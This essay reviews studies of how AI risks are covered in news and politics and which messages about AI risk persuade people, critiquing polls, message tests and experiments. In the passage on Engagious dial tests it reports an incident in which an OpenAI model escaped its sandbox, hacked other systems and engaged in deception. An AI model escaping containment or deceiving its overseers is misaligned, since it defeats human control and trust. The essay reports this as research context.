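In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to categorise the AI harms reported in 16,312 articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Half of the articles (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third (32.9%) mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, and 1.9% mentioned environmental harm, which Bender accuses companies of hiding. In a check, the model had put about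 15% of the harms in a clearly wrong category, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers show a similar pattern. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 that were really about AI, published up to October 2023. Short-term risk was central to 31 of them and long-term risk to 11. Both kinds became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risk increased more. No politician or campaign group wrote one about long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written a piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified that piece.

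These figures show that existential risk did not dominate the news, at least up to October 2024. They can't show whether it displaced other coverage, because discrimination might have received even more attention if nobody had warned of extinction. To test this, researchers would need to compare similar newspapers or periods that differed in how much they covered extinction, and none of these studies does so.

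The evidence on politics is similar. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports by 18 US state committees set up to study AI. Eleven of the reports (61%) discussed discrimination or toxic content, and none discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Of the academic papers used for comparison, 48% mentioned such goals. Yet the committees covered most risks briefly and AI's benefits in more depth. If they neglected present harms, talk of AI pursuing its own goals was not the cause, and enthusiasm for the technology is a more likely explanation.

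In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that warnings of extinction distract institutions from present harms. Critics claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present. For each claim, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether the effect takes attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow about eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Against the claim about legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from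 the largest models. They also cite figures suggesting that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. Their examples rule out the claim that politicians have stopped dealing with present harms. The examples are weaker evidence against partial distraction, because attention to those harms can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

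The critics have a better example in the British government's 2023 international summit, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues respond that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits do. Policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

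### What worries people now

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Politico poll also found that most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity (described in Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

People still seem to worry more about immediate harms than about extinction. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the Quinnipiac results, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Job loss was the main fear in a survey that TechRadar covered in August in *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American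 workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

Polls that ask about a single risk can't show which risk concerns people most, because a person can be concerned about all of them. Wording also affects the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that 37% of people chose the middle answer when the polling organisation Pew offered one.

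A smaller survey for the website Clearer Thinking, reported by Travis M. in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 issues on the same five-point scale, so the ratings can be compared directly. Misinformation ranked highest, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in almost everything, ranked lower, though the survey did not ask about extinction by name.

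For every pair of issues, people who were more concerned about one also tended to be more concerned about the other. If worrying about one danger left people less able to worry about another, at least some pairs should show the opposite. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and it may partly reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers throughout a survey. Worries about jobs also grew while most Americans took the threat of extinction seriously. This is ambiguous too, because more capable AI could be increasing both fears, and job worries might have grown faster without the warnings.

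## Which messages about AI risk move people?

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI, showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

### Picking the best and the worst

The other themes were weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Each theme had three messages, making 18 in all. In the MaxDiff test, each participant picked the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages, 15 times over. On average, each message therefore appeared about 3,540 times:

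1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18 ≈ 3,540

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If people picked a message about jobs as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be:

(1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540 ≈ 0.17

Each MaxDiff question produces one "best" and one "worst" message, which prevents people from giving everything a high rating but also makes the scores of all 18 messages average out at about zero. Some messages would therefore score below zero even if all 18 could persuade people to sign a petition. The ranking shows that people found warnings of extinction less compelling than the alternatives, but it isn't evidence that the warnings put them off.

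The test also had no control group and did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who already fears losing their job may pick a message about jobs because they agree with it, without being persuaded of anything. The researchers did not record whether anyone acted, either. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

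Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored so low that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, while the other two scored about zero on average. A weak message could have lowered the existential risk theme's score in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

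Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the communications agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they would not want the low ranking for its own sake. But they argue that campaigns should start with everyday harms, and the ranking supports that strategy.

### Why did extinction come last?

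Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death and underestimate exponential growth, which makes warnings about rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic. They also argue that people engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Most parents can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI risk.

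Avoidance of death does not explain the ranking well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and still ranked third, above inequality and mental health. The lack of a personal reference point is a more plausible explanation. A simpler possibility is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction, or don't expect it soon.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives some support to this. The research organisation asked people whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 31.2% disagreed. Of these, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23.4% that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% that AI was not a threat yet. People may not know their real reasons, and someone who avoids thinking about death is unlikely to say so. Some objected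 only to the comparison with nuclear war and might still support measures to make AI safer.

### A compelling argument about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts on whether arguments change people's beliefs. The group calls the survey "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. They estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Then they read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate.

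In the largest round, of 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate before reading was 24%, and the average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3%. If the 175 people who changed their estimate had each moved up or down at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The arguments may have had a small effect, but this is weak evidence for one.

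One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People may call an argument compelling because it is well written, interesting or familiar, so a high rating is poor evidence that it changed their minds.

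Arguments about human activity getting out of hand raised estimates most. The argument that experts take the risk seriously raised them least, though campaigners often use it. One possible reason, suggested by a reader of the article, is that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Many participants had started with a higher figure, so the example may have lowered their estimates towards 5%. But only about 45 people would have read each argument in the largest round, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

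In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the two later rounds where it reports removing the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Still, a campaign message that works on its own may fail when opponents reply to it, as they usually do in politics.

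The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal. These differences are a reason to be wary of an average change of about 1%.

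Effects can look larger when studies ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a small pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But participants may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted, and they may not have remembered exactly how worried they were before.

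### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal presentation might persuade people more. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

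Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, analysed the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers treated each range as its midpoint. The median is the middle answer, so it jumped 20 points when that answer moved up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

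People who knew little about the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard or read "a little" about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. However, people rated their own knowledge after the event. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might have rated it lower than they would have beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

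The study had no control group, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice, or from spending an hour thinking about it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would overstate the effect.

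Both researchers also took part in the event, one as the speaker whose argument they were testing. The survey was anonymous, which makes a demand effect less likely but does not rule it out. The result is good evidence that opinions rose among attendees, but much weaker evidence that a similar talk would persuade people who had not chosen to attend.

### One-sided articles and a control group

A randomised experiment in May 2024 tested whether articles could change opinions more widely. The participants came from an online panel and matched the US census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, another read a 405-word one on its risks, and a control group read nothing more. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education,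 for example, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might stop learning to write.

Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how their average answers differed from the control group's:

| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future impact on daily life (higher is better) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
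| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

(The published figures for the second and third outcomes are identical, which may be a copying error.)

The article on risks had larger effects than the article on benefits. It reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it increased support for regulation. A campaigner who measured only how negative people felt about AI would overestimate how much the article had increased their support for regulation.

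The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which weakens the comparison with the control group. People in that group had no article to read, so the impatient ones stayed in, and the group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two. If impatient people hold different views about AI, the removals would account for some of the differences from the control group. Both article groups faced the same rule, however, and their average views of AI's impact differed by 1.2 points, which is strong evidence that the articles influenced those views.

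These effects are much larger than those of the single sentences in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read about social progress, and 55% among those who read about Pandora's box and a warning that AI could end humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction also had small effects. A full article gives people more reasons and examples, so the larger effects may come from the amount of information, the choice of dangers or both.

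Optimistic messages can also change views on policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans. People who read a positive message about AI's environmental impact became more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting technology that uses AI. The benefits article in the 2024 experiment did not reduce support for regulation, possibly because it covered many subjects, while Brodeur and colleagues asked about only one.

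### When a warning becomes news

Many objections to warnings about catastrophe stem from doubt that it could happen, which a real incident might reduce. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests of messages about AI safety in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting.

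In July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes this as fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the company leaders with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. The attack involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and no longer found people dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

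Engagious does not name a client, give the size of the groups or publish the dial scores. Even with the group sizes and scores, the two rounds could not show that the incident caused the change, because Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the dangers sound like Hollywood. The August participants may also have been more receptive than the earlier ones anyway. Within a focus group, one horrified participant can influence the others, so their reactions are not independent evidence. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would need to randomly assign people to hear otherwise identical scripts with or without it.

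Participants in July supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result did not depend on the incident, and it may be the most useful one for campaigners. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation". People may therefore support a safety law without accepting the argument that its drafters find most important.

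*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of stories about individual victims of AI. People found the story about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI the most compelling, although it was hypothetical and all the others came from news reports. This counts against the idea that people respond only to harms that have already happened, but this result, too, is about how compelling people found the stories, not whether their beliefs changed.

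### From opinions to signatures

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tested how messages affect people's willingness to act. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to present different AI harms to different groups, then measure what people intended to do and whether they took steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

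The resulting trial, in March 2026, was randomised and preregistered, and had 3,467 British participants. According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction came last, as in the Seismic Foundation's test, but jobs did less well than they had there. The earlier test did not include the environment as a theme, so it could not have shown that environmental harms would score highest.

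The scores are not percentages of people, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that environmental harms produced seven times as many activists. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a stated intention. But the essay does not break the signatures down by harm, so it is unclear whether messages about the environment produced more of them than messages about extinction.

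The essay compares the trial with two campaigns outside it. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to the protesters, because attending a march takes much longer than signing a petition. The residents were also opposing a particular building and could influence a local decision. A campaign against extinction risk might attract more people if it made an equally specific demand, whichever danger it mentioned first.
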